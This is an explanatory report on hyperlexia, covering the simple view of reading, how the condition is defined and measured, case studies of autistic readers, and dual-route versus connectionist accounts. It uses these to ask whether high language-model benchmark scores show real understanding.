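# Hyperlexia and language-model benchmarks: whether fluent reading shows understanding

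## Decoding, comprehension and the question about test scores

Hyperlexia is early, mostly self-taught word reading that is well ahead of the reader's comprehension or general ability, together with a strong interest in print. A hyperlexic child may read a newspaper paragraph aloud without an error and then be unable to say what it was about. The child has decoded the paragraph perfectly but comprehended much less of it. Decoding is turning written words into their spoken forms, while comprehension is working out what words, sentences or passages mean and being able to use that meaning.

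A similar question arises about language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. If a model answers nearly every question correctly on a reading comprehension test, did it understand the passages or reach the answers some other way? This report compares the two cases to examine what a test score shows, and does not suggest that a hyperlexic child reads like a machine.

### The simple view of reading

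In 1986 Gough and Tunmer, in *Decoding, Reading, and Reading Disability*, proposed what they called a simple view of reading. It treats reading comprehension as the product of two skills:

R = D × C

D is decoding. C is language comprehension, or how well a person would understand the words if someone else spoke them. R is how well the person understands them in print. Each runs from 0 (no skill) to 1 (perfect skill). Four years later, Hoover and Gough replaced C with L in *The Simple View of Reading* and kept the rest.

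The two skills multiply because, as *Some Observations on a Simple View of Reading* states, neither without the other "leads to any amount of reading". Someone who can pronounce written Italian but doesn't know the language understands nothing, and an average five-year-old follows speech well but cannot yet read. If reading were the average of the two skills, both people would count as halfway to literacy.

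Three invented readers show what follows.

| Reader | Decoding (D) | Language comprehension (C) | Reading comprehension (R) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 0.95 | 0.20 | 0.19 |
| Ben | 0.20 | 0.95 | 0.19 |
| Cara | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.19 |

Ada pronounces almost everything but understands little, whether she reads it or hears it. Ben understands almost everything he hears but can barely read words. Cara is weak at both. A teacher who sees only the last column cannot tell them apart and would not know how to help. Perfect decoding would raise Ada's score only from 0.19 to 0.20, while raising her language comprehension to 0.50 would raise it to about 0.48. Ben would gain much more from better decoding than from better language comprehension. Gough and Tunmer identify Ada's profile with hyperlexia, Ben's with dyslexia (a specific difficulty in learning to read words), and Cara's with what they call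 "garden variety" reading disability.

### Testing each part

Since one total can hide opposite causes, researchers test decoding and comprehension separately. They usually test decoding by asking the child to read a list of words aloud, without sentences that could help the child guess. Irregular words such as "yacht" break the usual spelling rules, so a child who pronounces one correctly has probably learned that particular word. Nonwords such as "fash" are pronounceable but meaningless letter strings. The child has never met them and can read them only by knowing how letters map to sounds. Gough and Tunmer regard nonwords as the purest measure of decoding. They cite a 1972 study by Firth, in which average readers read 118 of 170 nonwords correctly and poor readers of similar intelligence read 35.

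For language comprehension, the tester reads a story aloud and asks the child about it. For reading comprehension, the child reads a story and answers the same kind of question. Hoover and Gough drew on a Texas project that had tested 254 children who spoke English and Spanish. The children read up to 42 nonwords, from "hin" to "conspartuble". They read some stories and listened to others with a parallel structure, so that one story being harder could not explain a gap between reading and listening scores. The child retold each story, and the tester then asked about anything the child had left out. Each part of the story earned seven points if the child retold it in full, and five if the child completed it only after a question.

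Retelling a story measures more than understanding, because it also takes memory and fluent speech. A child who followed the story but finds it hard to retell will lose points. That is one reason to use several tests for each skill, as Pulliam, Feldman and colleagues (2025) did in *Associations Between Audiovisual Integration and Reading Comprehension*. They tested 50 autistic and 50 non-autistic children aged 8 to 17. Their decoding measures included the Test of Word Reading Efficiency, which has timed lists of real words and of nonwords. Their language comprehension measures included a general language test and a picture vocabulary test. They measured passage comprehension with two published reading tests, and in both groups decoding and language comprehension each helped to predict the scores.

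The formula can be tested when its terms are measured separately. If D is 1, then R equals C, so a perfect decoder should understand print exactly as well as speech. Gough and Tunmer checked this against a 1982 study by Healy of 12 hyperlexic children with an average age of 8.2 years. The children's reading comprehension was typical of age 6.3 and their listening comprehension of age 6.0. Healy had suggested that advanced decoding might interfere with understanding print. If it did, the children should have understood speech better than print, but on average they did not. This result is what the simple view predicts, although the group was small and the two averages can agree even if individual children's scores differ.

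The Texas data allow a more direct test of whether decoding and listening comprehension multiply. If they do, better listening should help good decoders a lot and non-decoders not at all, whereas if reading ability were an average of the two skills, better listening would help everyone equally. Among the 135 first-graders who could read almost no nonwords, stronger listeners were no better at reading. Among the 25 best decoders in that grade, each extra level of listening went with about 0.64 of a level of reading.

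Other results from the same children leave the exact formula open to doubt. Hoover and Gough found that a weighted sum of the two skills accounted for 72 to 85 per cent of the variation in reading comprehension, depending on the grade, and that adding the product of the skills explained another one to seven percentage points. When they entered the product first, the separate skills still explained some additional variation. The claim that reading comprehension needs both skills is better supported, and it is the claim that matters for interpreting scores.

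### What a dissociation allows one to infer

Psychologists use the term "dissociation" for a pattern like Ada's, where one ability is intact or advanced while a related one is weak. On its own, this pattern is limited evidence that the abilities are distinct, because understanding a paragraph might be harder than pronouncing it. Any general difficulty would then show up in comprehension first.

A second person with the reverse pattern makes that explanation much less plausible. Davies, in *Double Dissociation*, traces the idea to the neuropsychologist Hans-Lukas Teuber, who in 1955 described pairs of brain-injured patients. One patient fails task II and does normally on task I, and the other fails task I and does normally on task II. Neither task can then be just the harder version of the other. Hoover and Gough treat hyperlexia and dyslexia as such a pair, though they warn that these are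 extreme cases and may say little about ordinary readers. Milder versions do turn up in ordinary schools. *Language deficits in poor comprehenders* (2006) compared 57 eighth-grade pupils who had specific trouble with comprehension and 27 who had specific trouble with decoding. (The researchers picked the pupils by their scores, so these numbers give no idea of how common each profile is.)

Researchers dispute how much follows from a double dissociation. Davies argues that it never proves the mind has two separate components, and supports that conclusion only as the best available explanation, which a better one could displace. The inference is harder to make for children. An adult with a brain injury had a working system before the injury, so psychologists can ask which part of it broke, but a child with a developmental condition never had that system. Thomas and Karmiloff-Smith (2002), in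 *Are developmental disorders like cases of adult brain damage?*, point out that the usual inference assumes everything apart from the weak skill developed normally. They call this assumption "Residual Normality" and think it is often false, because a growing brain compensates and one early difference can alter much else.

McClelland and Lupyan, in *Double dissociations never license simple inferences about underlying brain organization*, support the warning with a simulation. They trained a small neural network to form English past tenses, both regular ("liked") and exceptional ("went"). Undamaged, it got every verb right. When they removed 80 per cent of its connections before training, it got 75 per cent of regular verbs and 22 per cent of exceptions right. When they instead hid the regular ending in 60 per cent of cases during training, it got 38 per cent of regular verbs and 97 per cent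 of exceptions right. They do not offer the network as a realistic model of any child, but it is enough to show that a textbook double dissociation can arise without separate components for the two kinds of verb.

Not everyone accepts that development changes the inference so much. According to Thomas and Karmiloff-Smith, Jackson and Coltheart reply that one can ask what is wrong with a reading system now without asking how it became that way. That reply still assumes that the system has separable parts, which is the point in dispute.

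Hyperlexia and dyslexia show that people can be good at decoding and poor at comprehension, or the reverse. A high test score for one therefore doesn't guarantee the other, whether or not the brain processes them separately.

### Language models and what their scores measure

A language model is a neural network that developers train to predict text. It receives text as tokens, which are often whole words and sometimes parts of words ("hyperlexia" might be three tokens). From a sequence of tokens, the model computes a probability for each token that could come next. In training, an automatic procedure compares these probabilities with the actual next token, slightly adjusts the network's connections to make that token more probable, and repeats this over an enormous amount of text. Developers usually then train the model further to answer questions and follow instructions. In a reading test,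 the model receives the passage and the question as one sequence of tokens and produces an answer one token at a time. The model doesn't have to pronounce anything, so its score has no separate decoding part.

Researchers compare models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test items with a scoring rule. Ananya's *AI's understanding and reasoning skills can't be assessed by current tests* gives several examples, including a set of some 16,000 multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects and a reading test called Discrete Reasoning Over Paragraphs. The result is usually a single figure, the share of correct answers, and models sometimes beat people on it. As with Ada and Ben, a single figure hides where a system succeeds and where it fails. Ananya cites this complaint from the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell and colleagues.

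A deeper problem concerns what psychologists call construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the ability that its users say it measures. A mathematics exam in difficult English has poor construct validity for pupils who are new to the language, because their marks depend partly on their English. The danger with benchmarks is that they are named after broader abilities than their items test. In one well-known test of common sense, a tree crashes through the roof of a house, and the owner must have "it" removed in one version and repaired in the other. The model has to say whether "it" is the tree or the roof. A person answers by picturing the scene, but a program could get the "repaired" version right because texts mention repaired roofs more often than repaired trees.

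Mitchell concludes that beating people on a benchmark named after an ability is different from beating them at the ability. Yanai Elazar, a language-model researcher whom Ananya interviewed, goes further and treats a good score as evidence only about that set of items. Other researchers draw a milder lesson and want harder, more varied tests. But harder items help only if the added difficulty requires understanding.

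In the simple view, D cannot be more than 1, so R cannot be larger than C. Anyone whose reading comprehension really is 0.90 must have language comprehension of at least 0.90. But R is an ability, and a tester has only a test score. In hyperlexia, the comprehension test reveals the gap between decoding and comprehension, because the child reads the word list superbly but does much worse on questions about a passage. A model, however, might pass the comprehension test without comprehension. If that can happen, its score may be far higher than its R, and a high score no longer implies a high C.

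Dentella, Günther and colleagues (2023) describe how success on specialised tasks has led to the claim that models understand and reason with language as people do. That inference is justified only if a system without understanding would have scored lower, and anyone who makes it has to show this. Sceptics need evidence too, because showing that a model could reach the right answers without understanding does not establish that a particular model did so.

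## What hyperlexia is and how it is identified

Psychologists identify hyperlexia from a gap between two scores, but they still disagree on which scores to compare and how large the gap must be. Their choices affect how many children count as hyperlexic and how strong the link with autism appears.

### Origin of the term and its criteria

Researchers described the pattern long before they had a word for it. Ostrolenk, Gagnon and colleagues (2024), in *Enhanced interest in letters and numbers in autistic children*, cite a work from 1918. Macdonald (2020), in *Understanding emergent literacy and improving reading comprehension of preschool children*, credits the term itself to Silberberg and Silberberg, who introduced it in 1967. In 1982 Needleman proposed four features for identifying hyperlexia:

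- The child has a developmental condition, such as autism.
- The child began to read early and without formal teaching.
- The child reads words much better than their comprehension or general ability would suggest.
- The child has a strong, sometimes compulsive, interest in print.

Each of the four features excludes a different group of children. The first excludes a three-year-old who reads early but has no developmental condition, and the second excludes a child who learned to decode well from good lessons at seven. The third excludes an early reader who understands everything they read and whose general ability is just as advanced. The fourth excludes a child who reads early only because an adult insisted on it.

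The list does not define "much better". In a 2002 study of children with developmental delays, Grigorenko and colleagues required decoding to be two standard deviations, or two years, above measured intelligence. A standard deviation measures how widely scores spread around their average. Many intelligence tests set the average at 100 and the standard deviation at 15, so the required gap on that scale is 30 points.

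Such a cut-off can include average readers and exclude exceptional ones. Suppose Dan has a measured intelligence of 70 and a word-reading score of 100. He qualifies because the gap is 30 points, although he reads no better than the average child of his age. Eve has a measured intelligence of 120 and a word-reading score of 145. She reads words better than all but one or two children in a thousand, but she does not qualify because her gap is only 25 points. The two-year version is much harder to meet at four, when most children cannot read at all, than at twelve. Neither version considers how much the child understands.

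### Two boys and their scores

*Meta-linguistic awareness skills in Chinese-speaking children with hyperlexia* (Luo and Su, 2023) gives a full set of scores for one child, TYH, a Cantonese-speaking boy in Hong Kong. He was nine years and five months old, attended a mainstream school, and had been diagnosed with autism at two. His parents said he started to read at five without formal instruction and liked to sound out the words he saw around him.

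| What the test measured | TYH's score | Compared with test norms |
|---|---|---|
| Reading single characters aloud | 140 of 150 | About 2 standard deviations above his school grade |
| Non-verbal reasoning | 22 of 36 | Standard score of 80, where 100 is average |
| Understanding sentences | 31 of 65 | More than 3 standard deviations below average; typical of age 5 years 4 months to 5 years 7 months |
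| Understanding paragraphs | 10 (no fixed maximum) | 3 standard deviations below average; typical of age 5 years 8 months to 6 years 7 months |

TYH's character reading is two standard deviations above the norm, or about 130 on the scale where 100 is average. This is 50 points above his non-verbal score, well over the 30-point cut-off, though the comparison is rough because one norm is for his grade and the other for his age. He also reads better than he comprehends, a gap the cut-off does not measure. Both comprehension tests come from a scale of oral language, so trouble with print cannot explain his low scores. In the simple view of reading, he has high decoding (D) with low language comprehension (C).

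TYH's reading looks less exceptional beside that of other children in the study. Luo and Su also tested 12 typically developing children of about his age, who read 116 of the 150 characters on average. TYH read 140, but the children's scores varied so widely that the difference could easily have arisen by chance. A second group of 14 children, about three years younger, had non-verbal scores closer to his. They read 34 of 65 words on average, while TYH read 64. Their scores also varied so widely that even this difference fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. Whether his reading counts as advanced therefore depends partly on the comparison group, but the evidence that his comprehension is low is much clearer.

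Another test shows how narrow the strength can be. TYH heard four two-syllable words that shared a written character and had to pick the word in which the character had a different meaning. He got 9 of 34 right, about what guessing would give, while children his age averaged 19.5. Luo and Su suggest that he may connect whole characters directly with their sounds, though they found no direct evidence of this.

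Comprehension is not always easy to measure. *A case of hyperlexia in an autistic boy* (Jarrett, 2006) describes a four-year-old whom Atkin and Lorch studied in London. The boy rarely spoke spontaneously, and he tested at a mental age of one and a half. Yet he correctly pronounced irregular words that children do not usually meet before age nine. His mother remembered him looking through newspapers with unusual intensity before he was two, and said that his reading "just happened". When the researchers showed him Greek letters, he tried to read them as English letters and numbers.

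He clearly meets a criterion that compares decoding with general ability. It is harder to tell how far his decoding exceeds his comprehension, because he communicated too little to show what the words meant to him. He showed few signs of understanding speech, but a child who does not answer questions may still know some of the answers. His mental age may also have been underestimated, since a child can lose points on tests of mental age by not responding.

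Some children even read before they talk. *Visual recursion without recursive language* is a case study of A., an 11-year-old autistic boy who speaks very little. It reports that his first language of any kind appeared at about two and a half, when he read aloud the captions on picture cards. At 11, he scored at the level of a child of about four on a picture vocabulary test. Most of the words he understands are names of things that a picture can show.

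### How common hyperlexia is, and its link with autism

Single cases cannot show how typical such children are. In 2017 Ostrolenk and other colleagues published a systematic review of 82 individual cases and 22 group studies. Of the 912 participants in the group studies, 315 were hyperlexic. That proportion does not indicate how common hyperlexia is, because researchers recruited many of the participants for comparison.

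Of the individual cases, 84 per cent were autistic or had several autistic features. Estimates of how many autistic children are hyperlexic were much lower, from 6 to about 21 per cent, and rose as the criteria loosened. The hyperlexic children had almost always begun to read before the age of five, so TYH started late by comparison.

The figure of 84 per cent partly reflects how researchers find and define cases. Needleman's first feature excludes children without a developmental condition, so researchers who apply it never report such children as hyperlexic. Typically developing early readers also have less reason to see a clinician, and clinicians write most case reports. But the criteria require only a developmental condition, not autism specifically, so autism's prominence among the cases suggests a real link, though its exact size is uncertain.

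In a 2007 study that Luo and Su discuss, Newman and colleagues compared hyperlexic autistic children with autistic children of the same age who were not hyperlexic. The hyperlexic children read both real words and nonwords better, so autism alone does not account for their skill at reading words.

The other group consisted of typically developing children who read single words as well as the hyperlexic children did. The two groups performed equally well on every reading-related task except reading comprehension, where the hyperlexic children did worse. Because the groups decoded words equally well, weaker decoding cannot explain why the hyperlexic children understood less of what they read.

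Newman's team chose the hyperlexic group from parents' reports of "exceptional and precocious reading of single words" rather than by a test cut-off. Some parents may have missed early reading, which would have put a few hyperlexic children in the wrong group. These errors would make the two autistic groups look more alike, so they are unlikely to have created the difference in word reading. Luo and Su raise the more serious problem that typically developing children with the same reading level may have higher general ability, which could account for some of their advantage in comprehension.

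Newman and colleagues concluded that hyperlexic children read single words in broadly the same way as other children. Macdonald later compared the same three kinds of group at preschool age and concluded instead that the hyperlexic children relied less on the sounds within words.

### Early interest in letters

Needleman's fourth feature, a strong interest in print, is much more common among autistic children than hyperlexia. Ostrolenk and colleagues studied all 701 children under seven whom doctors had referred to a public autism clinic in Montreal over four years. Of the 391 who received an autism diagnosis, 76 per cent spoke very little or not at all.

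The researchers used the clinicians' reports to rate each child's interest in letters as absent, moderate, intense or exclusive. Interest was intense or exclusive in 20 per cent of the reports on autistic children and 3 per cent of the others. For numbers, the figures were 17 and 2 per cent. The researchers then compared the groups' odds, where the odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it does not. After adjusting for the child's age and the assessing clinician, they found that autistic children had 2.78 times the odds of a higher level of interest in letters and 3.49 times the odds for numbers. The margins of error were wide, at 1.55 to 5.17 for letters and 1.85 to 6.96 for numbers, but both ranges lie entirely above 1, the value that would mean no difference.

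These reports are an imperfect record. Clinicians did not routinely ask about an interest in letters, and mentioned it only if it came up and seemed relevant to the diagnosis. A clinician who already suspected autism might have been more likely to record it. The study's senior author, a psychiatrist, had assessed about 60 per cent of the children.

A second part of the study avoided most of these problems by questioning parents directly, by telephone. It covered 138 autistic children, 99 children from the clinic who were not autistic, and 76 typically developing children from local daycares. Parents reported an intense or exclusive interest in letters for 37 per cent of the autistic children, 23 per cent of the other clinic children and 25 per cent of the typically developing children. The difference between the autistic children and the other two groups was much smaller than the reports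 had suggested.

The children differed more in how they pursued the interest. Typically developing children scored far higher on social forms of it, such as bringing a book for an adult to read or pretending to read to others, while autistic children more often explored letters by themselves. The autistic children's interest began at a median age of 30 months, about the same as in typically developing children (28.5 months), and no later in those who hardly spoke. Some had taught themselves parts of a language that nobody around them used, and a few insisted on speaking English to parents who could not understand it. The parents suspected that the children had picked up these languages from tablets, television and YouTube. A qualitative study, *What do autistic children who are interested in letters and numbers do*, likewise describes children who learn through their own practice rather than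 from an adult's teaching, and whose interest tends to lessen at around four.

A strong interest in letters does not amount to hyperlexia. The autistic children in the telephone survey were, if anything, slightly less skilled with letters than typically developing children of the same age. Only three of the 138 could read full sentences, though those three had read their first words very early, at 24, 30 and 36 months. Ostrolenk and colleagues suggest that hyperlexia may be the extreme end of a broader attraction to print in autism. Their results fit that idea, but they questioned the parents only once and did not measure the children's comprehension, so they could not show which children became hyperlexic.

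Their survey also gives a reason to be careful with low scores. Parents described 33 of the autistic children as completely non-verbal, yet nine of these children could name letters and two could read some words. The parents may have thought the question was only about speech used to communicate, but a clinician who took their description literally would have missed these abilities.

### The dispute over definition

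Many definitions of hyperlexia, including Needleman's, require word reading to be ahead of comprehension or general ability. Researchers disagree about whether either gap is enough, and about whether a child must also have a developmental condition to count as hyperlexic.

Grigorenko, Klin and Volkmar (2003), in *Annotation*, reviewed the literature and argued for a narrow definition of hyperlexia. They describe it as a "superability" in a very specific group of people with developmental conditions, who read words unexpectedly well given their otherwise low measured intelligence. They reject the alternative view that hyperlexia is a disability in part of the general population, defined by a gap between word reading and comprehension.

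The two definitions differ in what is surprising about the child. Dan, whose measured intelligence is 70, might understand a story about as well as that score predicts, but his skill at reading words needs explaining. For a pupil of average intelligence who decodes normally but cannot follow a story, the poor comprehension needs explaining instead. Grigorenko and colleagues want to reserve the term for children like Dan. Their definition picks out a distinctive and puzzling skill, but it depends on an intelligence score, which is least reliable for children who speak little.

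Nation (1999), in *Reading skills in hyperlexia*, earlier reached a nearly opposite conclusion. She agrees that hyperlexic people have marked difficulties in other areas, but regards their reading as part of the normal variation in reading skills. People differ in how well they process the sounds, spellings and meanings of words, in their short-term memory and in how much they read, and she thinks an unusual combination of these differences can produce a hyperlexic reader. A preoccupation with reading may be crucial, and it would also give a child far more practice than other children.

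If Nation is right, hyperlexia has no natural boundary, and any cut-off is chosen for convenience. Many people should then have milder versions of the profile, and the eighth-graders with specific comprehension difficulties in *Language deficits in poor comprehenders* look like examples. But similar scores can have different causes. A. read words aloud before he had any other language, and this may not be a more extreme form of what happens when a schoolchild decodes well but understands poorly.

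The psychiatrist Darold Treffert draws the boundary more widely than Grigorenko and colleagues do, and then divides what is inside it. Treffert (2011), in *Hyperlexia III*, distinguishes three types:

- **Type 1:** typically developing children who read early.
- **Type 2:** autistic children for whom early reading is one part of their autism.
- **Type 3:** children who read early and have some autistic-like traits, such as repeating words or insisting on sameness, which fade as they grow older.

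Type 1 includes children with no gap between decoding and comprehension. A girl whom Treffert calls JT read at a sixth-grade level when she was three, and understood what she read. Treffert hesitates to call such children hyperlexic, because the word suggests a disorder. He is most concerned about type 3, because he believes clinicians often mistake children of this type for autistic and give their parents the wrong expectations.

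It is hard to tell type 3 from type 2 at the age when it matters. Treffert says that children with type 3 make eye contact and are affectionate with their families, but the same is true of many autistic children. The difference he stresses most is that the traits fade in type 3, which becomes visible only years later. This criterion also guarantees that type 3 has a good outcome, because a child whose traits persist is classified as type 2. One of his examples of type 3, a boy aged two and a half, recited the letters of "blue" and then announced the word, but his mother wrote that he did not know how to read.

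Treffert (2016), in *When a flair for reading is mistaken for autism*, draws on more than 200 reports from parents. The reports are a good source for the range of children who read early, but they cannot show how common each type is, because parents chose whether to write to him and those who doubted a diagnosis had a particular reason to. Some of Treffert's type 3 children might also be among the 84 per cent in the 2017 review, which counted cases with several autistic features as well as diagnosed cases of autism.

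The table applies the definitions to the same four readers to show where the definitions differ. Nation's view has no column because it sets no boundary for hyperlexia.

| Reader | Word reading far above intelligence, with a developmental condition (Grigorenko and colleagues) | Word reading far above comprehension | Treffert's types |
|---|---|---|---|
| TYH | Probably | Yes | Type 2 |
| The four-year-old in London | Yes | Probably, but hard to test | Type 2, or type 3 if his autistic traits fade |
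| JT | No | No | Type 1 |
| A pupil of average intelligence who decodes well but understands little | No | Yes | None, unless the pupil read early |

The definitions mostly agree about the two autistic boys and disagree about the other two readers.

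## How words can be read aloud without their meaning

Anyone who knows the letter sounds can pronounce an unfamiliar regular word without understanding it. Reading irregular words without understanding them is harder to explain, because sounding them out gives the wrong pronunciation. Yet the four-year-old in London whom Jarrett describes read irregular words well above the level expected for his age, while showing few signs of understanding speech. Psychologists have two main theories of how a reader could do this. In one, the mind links a word's stored spelling directly to its stored pronunciation. In the other, a single network learns to pronounce every kind of word, with some help from meaning.

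### The dual-route model

The first theory is the dual-route model. *The dual route model and the developmental dyslexias* (Castles, 2006) describes one route from print to sound that relies on a memory store of familiar written words and another that does not. The first route can go through the word's meaning or bypass it, so there are three ways to read a word aloud.

All three begin with the letters. As *A Principled Relation between Reading and Naming in Acquired and Developmental Anomia* explains, the reader has to identify each letter regardless of how it is printed, register its position (or "form" would look the same as "from"), and assign it to the right word on the page. The reader then has these options:

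- The spelling-to-sound route converts letters and letter groups into speech sounds by rule.
- The direct route finds the whole word in a store of spellings and goes straight to the matching entry in a store of pronunciations.
- The route through meaning finds the same stored spelling, then what the word means, and then how to say it.

The routes run at the same time. *Inhibitory Control Predicts Growth in Irregular Word Reading* uses the word "break" as an example. The rules produce "breek", while the store gives the correct pronunciation. Both results have the same sounds for b, r and k and conflict only on the vowel, so the rules give some help even with an irregular word. A reader who has not stored the word gets only "breek".

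The table shows what each route can do with three of Castles's examples.

| Letter string | Spelling-to-sound route | Direct route | Route through meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| "market" (regular word) | Correct | Correct if the reader has stored the word | Correct if the reader also knows what it means |
| "yacht" (irregular word) | Wrong | Correct if the reader has stored the word | Correct if the reader also knows what it means |
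| "gop" (nonword) | Correct | No entry | No entry |

A tester learns very little from hearing "market" read correctly, since any route could have produced the right pronunciation. Reading "gop" correctly requires the spelling rules. Reading "yacht" correctly requires a stored word, but the reader may or may not have used its meaning.

Some readers have trouble only with irregular words, and others only with nonwords. Castles describes two 17-year-old girls of at least average intelligence who both read at about the level of a ten-year-old. One, CD, read regular words better than irregular ones and pronounced "pint" to rhyme with "mint". The other, HM, read both kinds of word well but did very badly on nonwords. Among 53 boys with dyslexia, Castles and Coltheart found ten who had difficulty only with irregular words and eight who had difficulty only with nonwords. Most of the others were poor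 at both but clearly worse at one.

Children like CD usually have no weakness in vocabulary, so knowing what a word means is evidently not enough to read it aloud. This makes it easier to believe that knowing the meaning might not be necessary either.

Coltheart and colleagues also turned the theory into a working computer program, described in *DRC* (2001). Much of what slows people down when they read words aloud slows the program in the same way. That shows the design can work, though a quite different design might work equally well.

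### Testing the same words for sound and for meaning

Early studies of hyperlexia could not show that children used the direct route. Wong (2013), in *Reading without meaning*, points out that two studies from 1984 found hyperlexic children reading English words they did not understand, but nearly all the words were regular, so the children could have sounded them out.

Castles, Crichton and Prior (2010), in *Developmental dissociations between lexical reading and comprehension*, closed this gap by testing two hyperlexic children, JY and AD, on irregular words. Both children read aloud at normal levels or better but had great difficulty understanding spoken or written words. They read the irregular words as well as other children their age. The researchers then tested whether the children knew what the same words meant. Neither child was significantly more accurate at reading the words they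 could define than the words they could not.

That last comparison is more informative than a gap between two total scores. Two invented children, Finn and Gita, each try to read and define 40 irregular words. Both read 30 correctly and define 20 correctly.

| Child | Read correctly, of the 20 words the child can define | Read correctly, of the 20 words the child cannot define | Total read correctly |
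|---|---|---|---|
| Finn | 20 | 10 | 30 |
| Gita | 15 | 15 | 30 |

Their totals are identical, and both children read more words than they can define. But Finn never misreads a word he understands and reads only half of the others correctly, so meaning may well be helping him. Gita reads equally well whether or not she understands the word. JY and AD resembled Gita. Castles and colleagues conclude that readers have a direct route from spelling to sound that does not necessarily involve meaning.

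The comparison treats words a child cannot define as unknown, but a child may know roughly what a yacht is without being able to put it into words. If that happens often, the "unknown" words are partly known and the difference in reading accuracy shrinks. This is unlikely to explain the result fully, because JY and AD also did badly on other tests of word comprehension. The comparison also used few words. If Gita had read 17 of the words she could define and 13 of the others, that difference would not have been statistically significant either. The result therefore rules out a strong dependence on meaning more convincingly than a slight one.

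### Nonwords and the sounds within words

Several studies reviewed by Luo and Su found that hyperlexic children can usually read nonwords. They couldn't do this if they relied only on stored words, so they must have learned something general about how spelling relates to sound, usually without being taught.

Hyperlexic children may read new words by comparing them with words they already know rather than by applying letter-by-letter rules. Luo and Su describe an experiment in which one hyperlexic child and ten other children of equal reading ability read nonwords. The hyperlexic child did as well as the others on nonwords that resembled real words, such as "nove" and "drowl", but worse on those that did not, such as "fwov". A child can read "nove" by analogy with a stored word such as "drove", but has to build up "fwov" from its letters because no word closely resembles it. This child seems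 to have relied more on stored words than the others did.

Tests of phonemic awareness, the ability to pick out the individual sounds in a spoken word, support the same conclusion. Cardoso-Martins and da Silva (2010) asked Portuguese-speaking children which of three words began with a given consonant. Hyperlexic autistic children did worse than both autistic children without hyperlexia and typically developing children with the same reading ability. In another study that Luo and Su review, three hyperlexic children had less phonemic awareness than their reading would suggest, and two were still below grade level in it seven or eight years later. Newman's team, however, found no significant difference between its hyperlexic group and the two comparison groups on tasks such as rhyming and swapping one sound for another.

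None of these studies found hyperlexic children to be unusually good at analysing speech sounds, so that skill probably does not explain their exceptional reading. It is less certain whether they are weak at it, because the tasks require a child to understand instructions such as "which word starts with this sound?", and many hyperlexic children have difficulty with spoken language.

Chinese is a different kind of test because its characters do not spell out individual speech sounds. Most characters contain a component that hints at the pronunciation, but the hint can mislead. Wong gives the example of the Cantonese character for "chess", which is pronounced *kei*, the same as the component inside it. The character for "sleep" is pronounced *min*, but the component inside it is pronounced *man*. Readers therefore have to learn many characters individually.

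TYH, the Cantonese-speaking boy whose character reading was far ahead of his comprehension, apparently read characters without paying much attention to how they are built. Luo and Su showed him real characters mixed with invented ones, some made of real parts in legal positions and others with parts that were misplaced or did not exist. He was worse than both comparison groups at judging character structure, though he recognised real characters normally. This fits Luo and Su's suggestion that he links whole characters directly to sounds, which is the direct route in the dual-route model.

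### The connectionist account

Connectionist researchers doubt that readers need separate routes for rules and stored words. They build networks of simple units whose connections strengthen or weaken with experience, like the past-tense network that McClelland and Lupyan used. *Connectionist Models of Reading* (Seidenberg, 2007) describes an early network that learned to pronounce about 2,900 one-syllable words. Common words came up more often than rare ones during training. After each attempt, the training program adjusted the connections to bring the pronunciation closer to the correct one.

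The network uses the same connections for every word, so training on "save" also improves its reading of "gave", which has a similar spelling. Training on "have" has the opposite effect, so the connection strengths must be adjusted until all three words are read correctly. The network contains no explicit rules or list of exceptions. The first version read nonwords such as "jinje" poorly, a serious weakness in a theory of reading. *Understanding Normal and Impaired Word Reading* (Plaut, McClelland and colleagues, 1996) addressed this weakness with a better way of representing letters and sounds.

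The full theory links spelling, sound and meaning in a triangle. A reader can go from spelling to sound directly or through meaning, and both paths contribute. Since both theories allow reading without meaning, the existence of hyperlexia does not favor either one. Seidenberg gives a reason why pronunciation might develop before comprehension. Words with similar spellings usually sound similar but rarely have similar meanings. For example, "cat" looks and sounds like "cap", but their meanings are unrelated. A network therefore learns the link from spelling to sound faster than the link from spelling to meaning.

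The theories disagree about which words should be harder to read aloud when a reader's grasp of their meaning is weak. Wong explains that the dual-route model allows a reader with poor word knowledge to read every familiar word normally. In the connectionist account, the direct path works well for common and regular words, but rare irregular words need support from meaning. Such a reader should have the most trouble with words that are hard to picture, such as "guile", because their meanings give less support to begin with. Wong notes that Castles and colleagues used only words that are easy to picture, so their result is weakest for the words on which the two theories differ most.

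Wong, then an undergraduate in Hong Kong, ran a broader test with C.C.H., a hyperlexic autistic boy aged eight years and eleven months. Wong compared him with two groups of 19 typically developing children, one matched to his age and the other to his non-verbal mental age. C.C.H. knew fewer word meanings than expected for his age, but he read words and characters about as well as either group. Unlike JY and AD, he read words better when he knew their meanings. He was also less accurate with characters that were rare, irregular or hard to picture. Wong concludes that meaning contributes to hyperlexic reading.

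This fits the connectionist account but does not exclude the other one. The typically developing children had trouble with the same kinds of character, and C.C.H. read as well as they did overall. If his reading depended on meanings he lacked, he should have fallen behind them, particularly on the hardest characters. Frequent exposure could also explain, more simply, why he read known words better. A child sees some words far more often than others, and can learn both their pronunciation and their meaning from that exposure without either one helping the other.

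C.C.H. did have trouble with Chinese characters whose pronunciation changes from word to word, much as that of "wind" does in "wind farm" and "wind up". One such character has one tone in the Cantonese word for "more" and another in the word for "change". Wong tested 20 of these characters in 40 two-character words, and C.C.H. read these words significantly worse. Wong takes this as a sign that C.C.H. failed to use meaning. But a reader who had stored each two-character word as a unit could pronounce it correctly without understanding it. C.C.H. may instead have stored single characters, as TYH seems to have done.

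Evidence from adults is divided too. *Testing for the Dual-Route Cascade Reading Model in the Brain* reports that people with semantic dementia, a brain disease that gradually destroys knowledge of meanings, often become poor at reading irregular words. The connectionist account predicts this. But the disease damages the left temporal lobe, and injuries there can also impair irregular-word reading directly, so patients may be losing stored spellings along with meanings. Wong also cites studies of Chinese-speaking adults with impaired word knowledge who still read characters accurately, whether or not the characters were common, regular or easy to picture.

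There is good evidence that some readers can do what the direct route describes, which is to pronounce irregular words correctly without knowing what they mean. The evidence that this route is a separate part of the mind is weaker, because a network with no such part can behave in a similar way. A better test would use rare, abstract, irregular words and compare those whose meanings the child knows with those whose meanings the child doesn't know, when the child has seen both equally often.

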